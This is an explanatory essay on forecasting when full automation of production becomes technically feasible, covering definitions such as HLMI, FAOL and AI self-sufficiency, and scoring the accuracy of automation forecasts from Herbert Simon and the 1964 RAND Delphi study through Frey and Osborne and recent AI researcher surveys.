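# Forecasting When the Automation of All Production Becomes Technically Feasible

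## What does it mean for all production to be automatable?

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people would otherwise do. Machines already spin thread, sort mail and write software, though people still set them up, monitor them and repair them. Full automation of production is the hypothetical point at which machines could produce every good and service without any human work. Economists, AI researchers and professional forecasters have tried to estimate when this point will be reached, and their estimates range from a few years away to the next century.

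Much of that spread comes from people answering different questions. Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2026 in Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits on the future of AI, that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast. We therefore need to settle the definitions before discussing dates.

### One job, three dates

Work is *technically feasible* to automate when people could use known methods to build machines that can do it, whether or not anyone builds or uses them. It is *economically feasible* to automate when machines can do it at or below the cost of human workers. *Adoption* has happened when machines are doing the work in ordinary use. Forecasters often use "automated" to mean any of the three.

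*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and included a question about when a machine could wire a new house. The machine would get a one-sentence description of the task, plus whatever a human electrician would know about the house, and would have to physically install the wiring with no more human input. Researchers were told to count a task as feasible once "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year" if it chose to. Their pooled forecast was a 50% chance of feasibility within 17 years, or by about 2040. This definition sets no limit on cost, so the task would count as feasible even if the machine cost far more than an electrician.

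Some of the component skills exist. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (2026) describes a two-armed robot that installs brackets on a building site. Adjustable weights set how the operator and the controller share each subtask, from the person steering everything to the robot perceiving, planning and acting alone. In the case study, the robot aligns the drill, makes the hole, steadies the bracket and lines up the screw by itself, though the operator may still guide it roughly into position. The case study covers one task with a person on hand, and wiring a house takes a great many such tasks.

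The economic date depends on what electricians earn. Their median pay was $29.98 an hour in May 2024, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The lowest-paid tenth earned less than about $19 and the highest-paid tenth more than about $51 (converting annual figures at 2,080 hours a year). An employer would compare these wages with the whole cost of the machine, including moving it between sites and redoing its faulty work.

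Computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, provides the best figures on how far apart the technical and economic dates can be. The Brookings Institution's *The last mile problem in AI* found that 80% of vision tasks were technically feasible to automate, but only 23%, weighted by pay, were both feasible and worth the money. The gap came largely from the cost of adapting a general system to each business. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) allowed for firms automating only part of a task, and estimated that about 11% of the pay attached to vision-exposed tasks is attractive for a single firm to automate. Most of the saving came from partial automation.

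The cost of near-perfect accuracy matters for any forecast of full automation. Accuracy improves with more data, computing and model size, but with diminishing returns, so going from good to near-perfect can cost orders of magnitude more than getting to good. A firm that minimizes cost will therefore often automate only part of the work and keep a person for the rest. The share worth automating rises sharply when one system serves the whole economy, because many users then split the fixed cost. These estimates cover one kind of AI at current prices and don't set an upper limit for later years.

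Adoption follows a different timeline from technical feasibility. Most US states require electricians to hold a licence, and someone would have to decide how a machine gets one. *Japan's Shimizu tests humanoid AI robots on site* (Quirke, 2026) reports that Shimizu, one of Japan's largest contractors, is testing AI-controlled humanoid robots on its sites in response to severe labour shortages. These trials fall short of ordinary use, but a shortage of workers might lead firms to adopt machines before they are cheaper than human labour.

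The job may also change before any robot can do it. According to Prefabium's *Yazaki Innovations to Launch Prefabricated Home Wiring System in U.S. in 2026* (2026), the manufacturer Yazaki makes complete wiring assemblies in a Texas factory from the builder's plans, to replace much of the on-site installation, and has piloted them in three Florida homes. An economy needs wired houses, however the wiring is installed. A forecaster who asks when a robot will crawl through the joists as an electrician does may therefore get a later date than one who asks when houses can be wired without people.

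### The two survey milestones

Most expert forecasts refer to one of two milestones from the survey by Grace and colleagues and its predecessors. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) exists once machines, without human help, can do every task both better than people and at lower cost. *Full automation of labor* (FAOL) arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that unaided "machines could be built to carry out the task" better and more cheaply than people.

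Both questions told respondents to "*Think feasibility, not adoption*" and to ignore aspects of the work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a jury member. A robot could weigh evidence well and still not qualify as a juror, because the law requires a person. The exclusion keeps such cases from making full automation impossible, but its scope is vague, and respondents had to decide for themselves whether it also covers, for example, priests or live musicians.

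HLMI and FAOL are stricter than economic feasibility as defined above. They require the machine to be both better and cheaper than human workers, so on a literal reading, a machine that wired houses exactly as well as an electrician at half the price would not qualify. The questionnaire also uses "feasible" in two senses. For wiring a house, it means that a top laboratory could do it at any price, while for HLMI it includes beating human workers on cost. A respondent could consistently expect robot wiring in 2040 in the first sense and decades later in the second.

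A *task* is a single piece of work, and an *occupation* is the bundle of tasks that makes up one job. O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of work, contains 1,016 occupations and 18,796 tasks by Li and colleagues' count, or about 18.5 tasks per occupation. An electrician reads blueprints, installs wiring, tests circuits, traces faults, replaces broken equipment, keeps to the building code and trains apprentices. The survey's task, wiring a new house, is one of the easier ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics notes that installation in new buildings is often less complicated than maintenance in existing ones, where the wiring is harder to reach. A machine that could wire every new house in the country would still not automate the occupation, because the electrician's other tasks would remain.

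Respondents put FAOL more than sixty years later than HLMI, even though it seems to follow that machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap. They suggest that some people may have pictured physical manipulation when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or may have forecast adoption despite being instructed not to. The questions also differed in wording. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), only the HLMI question asked respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption.

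### Four readings of "all production"

On the weakest reading, all production is automatable if, for each task, somebody could build a machine that does it. This might take eighteen thousand different machines, none of which can do another's task, and nobody needs to have connected them.

Taking the occupation rather than the task as the unit adds the work of coordinating tasks, such as noticing that the fault is in the panel and not the outlet, stopping one task to start another, and dealing with the customer. One could describe this work as further tasks, which would make the two readings equivalent, but lists of tasks tend to leave it out.

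On a more demanding reading, all production is automatable only if machines could do all the work at once, at the scale of an economy. Suppose that automating task A takes 60 units of computing power, automating task B takes another 60, and the world has 100. Either task could be automated, but not both at once. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) expresses this limit as Σ Q(ω) ≤ Q, where Q(ω) is the computing devoted to task ω and Q is the total available. If Q has a ceiling, human labour can persist even though automating any given task takes only a finite amount of computing. Even if Q grows without limit, labour persists if at least one essential physical task would take an infinite amount of computing to automate. Constraints of the same form would apply to robots, electricity and copper. FAOL concerns whether machines "could be built" for any occupation, so it does not settle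 whether anyone could build enough of them for all occupations together.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computing can do all economically valuable work and reaches a related result. As computing expands, the economy automates every task essential to unhindered growth, but it may leave some inessential tasks entirely to people because the computing power that could do them earns more elsewhere.

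Under the last reading, the system must also build and repair its own machines. Cotra proposed this in January 2026 and called it a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems and the chips, power plants, mines and robots behind them, which together could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In an interview for Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* she described it as needing no cognitive or physical input from human labour. Engineers use "closure" for the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a system can supply, and this reading requires complete closure.

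Cotra's self-sufficiency milestone depends partly on adoption, as she acknowledges. AI systems might be able to maintain a power grid while people still did it, but if the people then vanished, the systems might not get robots into place in time. She considers the dependence on adoption an advantage, since she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate their own supply chain as soon as they can. Someone who doubts that will want a separate date for the capability alone. Self-sufficiency also doesn't have to cover everything people consume, since machines that could mine quartz and etch chips indefinitely would not need to bake bread.

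### Cheaper than which human?

Suppose a machine could do an hour's worth of an electrician's wiring for $25. It would be cheaper than the median American electrician but more expensive than one who earns $19 an hour. The same machine would be far too expensive to compete in a country where electricians earn $3 an hour.

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, measured how much such conditions matter. They had a language model judge, for 18,797 tasks in 124 economies, whether current technology could credibly take over a non-trivial share of the labour in that setting. The share of tasks exposed in this sense ranged from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43.2% of task-country pairs counted as exposed under American conditions but not under local ones. Wages are only part of the reason, because machinery, digital records and internet access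 also differ. The ranking does not simply follow income either, since China comes first. Exposure is a much weaker standard than full automatability. Still, a single world date for when machines become "cheaper than human workers" has to assume some country's conditions.

Automation also changes wages over time. In the model of *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages at first rise with automation because the economy grows more productive, and then collapse as full automation approaches. The maximum cost at which a machine can compete with a worker would therefore rise for a while and then fall, so machines would compete with very low-paid workers for the last tasks. In Restrepo's model, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing needed to reproduce the worker, so workers and machines would end up costing about the same.

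Grace and colleagues did not specify which country's or year's wages to use in HLMI and FAOL. One respondent may have compared the cost of future machines with today's pay and another with pay in a half-automated economy, since the wording allows both.

### Forecasts that leave out physical work

Many well-known forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition. Cotra quotes OpenAI's definition, which refers to systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", and Wikipedia's, which refers to "virtually all cognitive tasks". Neither definition covers every task, and Wikipedia's leaves out the physical part of production entirely.

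The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a much more exact version, defining AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every *primarily non-physical* occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with human performance in 2025 and may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The panel forecast when most of its own members would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) gave 2047.

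The pooled date for HLMI in the 2023 survey was also 2047, but the two dates do not confirm each other because they are forecasts of different things. HLMI includes physical tasks, allows no failures and requires the machine to be cheaper than human workers. The panel's AGI could arrive in 2047 and cost four times as much as the workers it outperformed, and the panel's question did not cover any of the 818,700 electricians' jobs in the United States.

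People can also conflate the two milestones within an argument. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) defines AGI as able to do any cognitive work, and separately assumes that machines will soon do any physical work as well. Its model, in which machines substitute perfectly for labour, requires both. Anyone who applies a date for cognitive AGI to that model's conclusions is therefore also making a forecast about robots. The opposite mistake is to take the late date for FAOL, 2116, as evidence that office work such as accounting is safe until then.

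### What would count as evidence

Showing that a single task can be automated takes a fair demonstration. For house wiring, a machine would have to wire unfamiliar houses from a one-line instruction and pass inspection, with no remote operator and every cost counted. The remote operator is the easiest thing to overlook. *A human-in-the-loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* includes a score for human control, near 1 when a person drives the work and near 0 when the robot does, and any claim of automation should report such a score. Testing the whole occupation would require a trial in old buildings with unknown faults.

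No list of successes can prove that machines can do every task, as HLMI requires, because a single task they cannot do would refute the claim. The practical approach is to sample tasks at random from a catalogue such as O\*NET, add the ones that sceptics nominate as hardest, and track whether the failures stop.

For whole sectors, Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence asking what would happen to output if all the people were removed. In every major sector today, as in the past, all output would be lost. Without farm workers, for example, tractors would sit idle. A sector reaches *adequacy* when machines could keep some production going alone, *parity* when removing the AI systems would reduce output more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would raise output, as in chess, where a human partner now only slows the computer down. For an economy, technical feasibility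 roughly means adequacy in all sectors at once. HLMI, which requires machines to do the work "better and more cheaply" than people, is much closer to supremacy.

Cotra concedes that adequacy will be hard to see when it comes, because nobody hands a sector over to machines that can barely run it. Strikes and evacuations might give a brief glimpse, but a test of self-sufficiency has to last long enough for the machines to wear out and for other machines to replace them. Employment figures are a poor substitute for such a test. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that electricians' jobs will grow 9% from 2024 to 2034, which could happen even if a laboratory had by then built a robot that does everything an electrician does.

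## How accurate were forecasts of automation made before 2000?

Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence, made the best-known forecast of full automation. In 1960 he wrote that the technical ability to replace people in every function of an organization was "much less than twenty-five years" away. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965) he wrote that "machines will be capable, within twenty years, of doing any work" a man can do. Both forecasts implied a date no later than 1985. Computers that year could not reliably take dictation, recognize a face or clear a table, and four decades later machines still cannot do many kinds of work.

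Simon's economic forecast did much better than those forecasts of technical feasibility. His 1960 essay, "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?", described which jobs people would still hold in the business of 1985. He predicted that people would keep their greatest comparative advantage in using the brain as a flexible problem-solver, in using the senses and hands flexibly, and in having legs that could carry all this over rough ground (quoted in Langlois, 2002, *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*). Langlois judged in 2002 that the essay's predictions "hold up remarkably well", and suggested that Simon's better-known predictions about AI research may not. Machines did take over tasks with a well-defined structure, while people moved towards work that involves ambiguity, surprise or getting around in physical space. The first item on Simon's list looks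 weaker now that language models solve a wide range of problems posed in words, but his points about hands and legs still hold.

Many people in Simon's circle expected that feasibility would soon stop mattering. In 1959 the RAND Corporation, a California research organization that worked mainly for the US Air Force, published *What have computers to do with management?* The paper argued that once the programming problems were solved, the choice between a person and a computer would depend less on feasibility and more on economics. Its reasoning about what would follow was sound, but solving the programming problems took far longer than researchers expected.

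### The RAND panel of 1964

A single forecaster may be an optimist, but Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, collected forecasts from 82 people on six subjects, including automation. They used the Delphi method, which RAND had developed to pool expert opinion. Panel members answered questionnaires separately so that a persuasive speaker or senior colleague could not sway them in person.

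The study had four rounds, about two months apart. Panel members first proposed developments they thought important. For each development, they then spread 100 percentage points over future periods. The organizers worked out the year by which each person's probability reached 50%, then calculated the median of these years and two quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. In the third round the organizers announced any consensus, reworded unclear questions and asked those who disagreed for their reasons. In the fourth they circulated the minority's reasons alongside the majority view and asked for new dates.

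The panels were small, and their membership changed from one questionnaire to the next. Of the 82 respondents, 42 were RAND staff or consultants. The attendance figures imply that 26 people answered at least one of the automation questionnaires, but only four answered all four, and eleven answered just one.

The table compares eight of the automation panel's 25 forecasts with what happened. Gordon and Helmer listed the developments in order of their median dates, so where their text gives no exact median, the table shows the two dates it must fall between.

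| Development | Median forecast | Middle half of answers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft | 1974 | 1970–1977 | Largely met: by the mid-1970s computers tracked US flights under radar control, though not every aircraft |
| Automated look-up of legal information | 1974–1979 | – | Met: the Lexis service opened in 1973 |
| Automation of office work and services that displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | – | Missed: US clerical employment grew throughout the 1970s |
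| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | – | About 40 years late: neural translation systems came into wide use around 2016 |
| Widespread automatic decision-making in management and national planning | 1979 | 1977–1997 | Partly met: computers scheduled stock and production, but people did the planning |
| Widespread robot services, such as refuse collection and household work | 1979–1990 | – | Missed: robot vacuum cleaners sold widely from 2002, but general household robots are still rare |
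| A machine that scores above 150 on standard IQ tests | 1990 | 1984–2000 | At least 30 years late: language models were the first programs that could take a whole test in printed English |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | – | Missed: driverless taxis opened to the public in 2020, in a few cities |

The panel's forecasts were good for storing, finding and tracking records, but poor for tasks that required a machine to understand ordinary language or move around among people and furniture. The errors were large relative to the forecasts. For example, the panel expected translation to take 10 to 15 years, but it took about 50.

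Some of these misses would be less serious if the forecasts had wide error bars. Gordon and Helmer found that the range containing the middle half of the answers was usually about as long as the time until the median date, so an event forecast for 2000 would have quartiles of about 1988 and 2024. They also asked three of the panels, including the automation panel, by what date they were 90% confident an event would happen. That date was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50% date. The median forecast for the IQ machine was 26 years ahead, so this ratio gives 90% confidence by about 2011, but the forecast had not come true by then either.

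The IQ question shows how much a forecast date can depend on wording. The organizers first asked the panel when computing machines would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and the upper quartile of the answers was "never". They then asked instead about a machine that "comprehends" IQ tests and scores above 150, and the median answer was 1995. For the last round they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to printed questions, and the median moved to 1990, with a much narrower spread. Gordon and Helmer counted this as a success for clearer wording, which in part it was, but the panel was now agreeing about a much smaller achievement than the one it was first asked about.

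The items also mix different kinds of milestone. The IQ machine only had to be available, household robots had to be in widespread use, and office automation had to displace a quarter of the workforce. "Displace" is ambiguous. The forecast was plainly wrong if it meant that a quarter of workers would have no work, but it is hard to refute if it meant only that they would have to change jobs at some point. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps a majority of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a specific date for something that could only happen gradually.

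### Did agreement make the forecasts better?

The rounds of feedback brought opinions closer together. On repeated questions, the final spread between the quartiles was typically five-eighths of the original. The automation panel converged least of the four panels Gordon and Helmer compared, with a final spread 73% as wide as the first.

Convergence is useful only if opinions converge on the truth. RAND researchers could check this with almanac questions, which have known answers, and found that the median moved towards the right answer more often than not. They could not check a forecast about 1990 in this way. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique published by RAND, examined about 150 Delphi studies and described their agreement as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He also found considerable evidence that experts and laymen often gave indistinguishable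 answers. Sackman conceded that he had suggested but not proved that most Delphi results were unreliable. He was also criticising a method whose design RAND's researchers kept changing over its first two decades (Daye 2018).

Later Delphi forecasts of automation made much the same mistake. *A 1975 Technology Forecast* (Baudin, 2020) quotes the results of a survey by an international institution for production engineering research. The respondents expected software that automated and optimized every step in making a part to be in wide use by 1980, and complete manufacturing plants to be fully automated by 1985. They knew factories well and were forecasting their own field only five to ten years ahead. Some plants later ran whole shifts with no one on the floor, but these were still rare at the end of the century.

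In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling asked the contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review it with hindsight. The forecasts had been over-optimistic, and many of the contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### The Triple Revolution and the 1966 commission

In March 1964, while Gordon and Helmer were finishing their study, a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". The three revolutions were in weaponry, human rights and "cybernation", the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. The signatories argued that cybernation was creating almost unlimited productive capacity that needed less and less human labour. They concluded that wages would stop working as a way of distributing income, and that the government should guarantee everyone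 an income as a right.

Almost all of RAND's panel members also considered unemployment from automation a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval. Most thought that countermeasures such as retraining and creating new kinds of jobs would prevent severe disruption. Gordon and Helmer themselves thought that only "the very ablest people" might be needed to manage the automated economy. One respondent, however, wrote that technology had no relation to the level of employment and was changing no faster than it had over the previous hundred years.

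Congress set up a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in 1964. Its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), accepted that machines eliminate particular jobs but denied that they were eliminating work in general. The commissioners blamed the high unemployment of the preceding years mainly on weak growth in demand. They expected that, over the following decade, growth in demand could offset rising productivity if the government managed the economy properly. They still recommended a minimum income and public jobs for people whom the labour market left behind.

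Events soon supported the commission. US unemployment fell from about 5% in 1964 to 3.5% in 1969, helped by a tax cut and spending on the Vietnam War. This is good evidence against the memorandum's account of the 1960s but rather weak evidence about anything later, because the commission looked only about ten years ahead. It also doesn't settle any question of feasibility. The memorandum more or less took for granted machines that could do most of the work, without asking when they would exist, and argued about who would get paid.

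### One hundred innovations by the year 2000

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale: "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better.

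About 45% of the hundred forecasts were judged correct. Accuracy varied widely among the nine fields into which Albright grouped them, and about 80% of those in computers and communication were correct. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Kay, reviewing the same group's forecasts, credits them with foreseeing the general use of automation.

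A business can use computers in all its operations and still need people to run them, as most businesses did in 2000, so the 80% is not a success rate for forecasts of full automation. The pattern does agree with the RAND results, since both sets of forecasts were most accurate about the storage and transmission of information.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, accepted Albright's method as reasonable but found the overall score hard to interpret. Nobody had asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same hundred items, so there is no way to tell how obvious the successes were at the time. Many items were also vague enough for the judges to disagree about whether they had happened. It isn't entirely clear that Kahn and Wiener meant to make predictions, since they denied trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. Such disclaimers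 were common; the Commission on the Year 2000, a group of scholars who published *Toward the Year 2000* (1967), described its aim as suggesting "alternative futures" more than predicting.

Muehlhauser nevertheless concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that their hundred "very likely" innovations would arrive by 2000. They also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, odds of five to one in favour, is a probability of 83%, so each of the "very likely" items should have had a higher probability than that.

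A Brier score measures the accuracy of forecasts as the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't. Lower scores are better. If Kahn and Wiener gave every item 90% and 45 of the hundred came true, their score was 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. The calculation depends on Muehlhauser's reading of what they meant, but even at 83% per item the score would be about 0.39.

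### Which mistakes recur?

The obvious error in these forecasts was optimism about dates. Simon, the RAND panel and the production engineers all underestimated how long it would take to automate work that most people find easy, such as following a conversation or tidying a room. Forecasters of the 1960s had seen computers do arithmetic and prove theorems, which people find hard, so it was natural to assume that the easy things would follow quickly. But participants in the RAND study did not expect every change to come too soon, and they greatly underestimated population growth. Their population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, and there were about 6.1 billion.

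Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions with their outcomes and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. The 1964 forecast about office work fits this finding well, because computers did spread through offices but the offices kept hiring.

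In Wise's sample, accuracy was at best weakly related to general technical expertise and unrelated to expertise in the particular subject. This agrees with Sackman's criticism of Delphi panels and makes the production engineers' failure less puzzling. Method may matter more than who is asked. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only method and time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy, with quantitative methods and short horizons doing better. Nearly all the forecasts of automation described here were qualitative judgements about events ten or more years away.

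### The forecasts people remember

Simon's 1965 sentence appears in many histories of AI, while Langlois describes the 1960 essay as "somewhat neglected". Confident forecasts that fail badly usually make better stories than cautious ones that turn out right. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov predicted in 1964 that robots would be "neither common nor very good" in 2014. He thought the 2014 World's Fair might exhibit a large, clumsy, slow robot housemaid. Gizmodo's *Asimov's 2014 Predictions Were Shockingly Conservative* called the hedge "right on the nose". Asimov was also one of the 82 respondents in the RAND study, whose automation panel expected household robots by 1990. Judging the period by its famous failures makes its forecasters seem more reckless than they were.

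Selective memory can also make past forecasts look more accurate than they were. In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) reviewed the 1964 study for RAND and counted automated translation among the many predictions that came true, although it arrived about four decades later than the panel expected. The panel was right that the technology was possible, but its date was one of its worst errors.

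The remedy is to score every forecast on a list fixed in advance, or a large sample collected without regard to outcome. Mullins took the second approach and set out to verify at least 400 forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Fixed lists have their own bias, though. Gordon and Helmer dropped some questions that they considered unimportant and on which their experts disagreed widely, so the published list leans towards questions on which experts could agree. Kahn and Wiener's list consisted of a hundred things that they expected to happen. Scoring such a list can show that an expected machine never came, but not how many machines came that nobody had thought to include.

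## How accurate have forecasts made since 2010 been?

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of American jobs are at high risk of automation. This is the most widely quoted automation forecast of recent years, but it is hard to score because it has no firm date. Later forecasters have more often given probabilities for dated events, so we can measure how accurate they were.

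### How Frey and Osborne reached 47%

Frey and Osborne condensed the O\*NET catalogue into 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand, choosing only those they felt most confident about, with 1 for automatable and 0 for not. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do every task in it, given enough data.

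They then trained a classifier on the 70 labels to cover the other 632 occupations. Its inputs were nine O\*NET scores per occupation, measuring three kinds of ability that Frey and Osborne considered hard to automate: perception and manipulation (such as finger dexterity), creativity (such as originality) and social intelligence (such as negotiation). The classifier combined the nine scores into a single number, *f*, and converted it to a probability that the occupation could be automated, 1/(1 + e^−f). Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if this probability was above 70%. High-risk occupations employed 47% of American workers in 2010.

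They trained the classifier on a random half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the other half, repeating this 100 times. Given one occupation labelled 1 and one labelled 0, it ranked the pair correctly about 89% of the time. This shows that the labels follow a consistent pattern in the nine scores, but the labels could still be wrong, because the test compared the classifier only with the opinions of the people who assigned them.

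Frey and Osborne described the high-risk jobs as automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", but this time horizon did not come from their calculation. The labelling question was about equipment that was state of the art in 2013. They suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the highest-scoring jobs automated first. A score of 90% therefore does not mean a 90% chance of automation by any particular year, and nobody can calculate a Brier score for it. They wrote that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated, though people often quote the 47% as if they had.

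The order in which they expected jobs to be automated is easier to check. They expected a first wave to automate most transport, logistics, office support and production work, followed by a plateau while engineers worked on machine dexterity. Creative and social work would come last. They rated science and engineering low-risk because they require creativity, and gave the work of mathematicians as an example. But they also wrote that even software engineers' work might soon be largely automatable, which fits the record since then much better than their general view of creative work.

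### Tasks, occupations and the OECD's check

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines usually take over tasks, not whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different things. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of these clerks could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. They gave retail salespeople a 92% probability, but only 4% of these salespeople could do their jobs without either.

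Arntz and colleagues used an OECD survey in which workers described what they did on the job. They estimated how these tasks related to Frey and Osborne's scores among American workers, and then predicted a score for each person's job. Only 9% of American jobs scored 70% or more, and the average across 21 countries was also 9%.

Arntz and colleagues got their 9% estimate by redistributing the scores behind Frey and Osborne's 47% among individual workers. They had no separate evidence about what machines could do, although the two figures are often presented as rival estimates. Part of the drop may be arithmetic. Most of the original scores were very high or very low, and a regression's predictions are normally less spread out than the data behind them, so fewer jobs will cross a 70% line even if the average hardly changes. Face-to-face contact is also an imperfect sign that a job is hard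 to automate. For example, a shop that installs self-service checkouts eliminates the conversation with the cashier instead of automating it.

The OECD paper *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021) tracked employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019, using risk estimates from later OECD work. Total employment grew in every country. Employment grew by 6% in high-risk occupations and 18% in low-risk ones.

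This is good evidence against mass job losses in the 2010s, and the gap between 6% and 18% suggests that the risk scores measured something real. But Frey and Osborne's claim was about feasibility, which employment figures don't measure. As with electricians, jobs can multiply after someone has built a capable machine, and they can disappear because of imports or changing tastes. For each occupation that Frey and Osborne labelled 1, a direct test would check whether anyone has built equipment that does all of its tasks. Their forecast runs to about 2033, so a negative result today would not quite refute it.

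### Scoring the 2016 survey of researchers

The surveys of AI researchers described earlier are easier to score because respondents gave probabilities and years. The 2016 survey covered 32 narrow tasks, such as transcribing speech and folding laundry. Levermore (2023) judged which of them AI systems had publicly achieved by February 2023. The forecasts implied that about nine would be achieved by then, and Levermore counted ten, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15.

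The researchers' Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if every date had been later by a factor of 1.5 (0.26) or sooner by the same factor (0.29), so the researchers had no strong overall bias towards early or late dates on these tasks.

A score of 0.21 is still a modest achievement. Ten of the 32 tasks happened, so giving each one a 31% chance would also have scored 0.21 (0.31 × 0.69). Nobody knew in 2016 that 31% was the right figure, so the researchers deserve some credit for getting the total about right. They also had some idea of which tasks would come first, since Levermore got a worse score of 0.31 by shuffling their dates at random. But this only made up for the cases where they were confident and wrong. Levermore's method was also slightly harsh on them, because it rounded most in-between probabilities down.

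The total was accurate partly because errors on individual tasks cancelled out. The researchers had given at least even odds to eight tasks, and four of these happened: grouping unseen objects, sorting very large lists, answering factual questions and winning at poker. The four that did not happen were winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games from 20 minutes of play, and folding laundry as well as people do. Six other tasks were achieved earlier than the researchers' median forecast, which was ten years for each: writing good Python code, transcribing speech, making video from a photograph, explaining game play, and answering two kinds of difficult question.

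Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text and code, and slower in games and robotics. The result for games may reflect laboratories' interests more than their abilities. In the survey, the researchers forecast what a top laboratory could do if it chose to, but Levermore could count only what laboratories had made public, and by 2023 the largest ones were putting most of their effort into language models.

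### Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post forecasts, has a similar record. Its staff analysed 64 yes-or-no questions related to AI and found a Brier score of 0.207 for the community's median forecast. A version that gives more weight to people with good records scored 0.182. An earlier analysis of a smaller set of questions had found 0.237, which led to criticism that the forecasts were close to chance.

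The staff replied that even a perfect forecaster gets poor scores on uncertain questions. When they simulated outcomes assuming the community's probabilities were exactly right, the score was worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs. The forecasts did better on 88 questions about quantities and dates. Their error, measured by averaging the Brier score over every possible threshold, was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that treated all values in the allowed range as equally likely.

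These results are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts of full automation are. The questions covered funding, legislation and company strategy as well as AI capabilities. Metaculus also averages each score over the time a question is open, so the scores include forecasts made shortly before the answer was known. A crowd that follows AI news closely could score well on this measure and still be wrong by decades about progress in robotics.

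### Mathematics and programming

The largest known errors since 2010 are in mathematics. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave AI even odds of proving publishable theorems by 2045 and solving long-standing open problems by 2050. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof was found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

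A milestone that researchers had expected to take 27 years therefore took three. Alpöge guided the approach, so a strict reader might insist on a proof produced without any human help, but even then 2050 would still look too late. Researchers in the 2016 survey were also far off on a lesser milestone. They expected AI to take 35 years to win the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best human score was 90.

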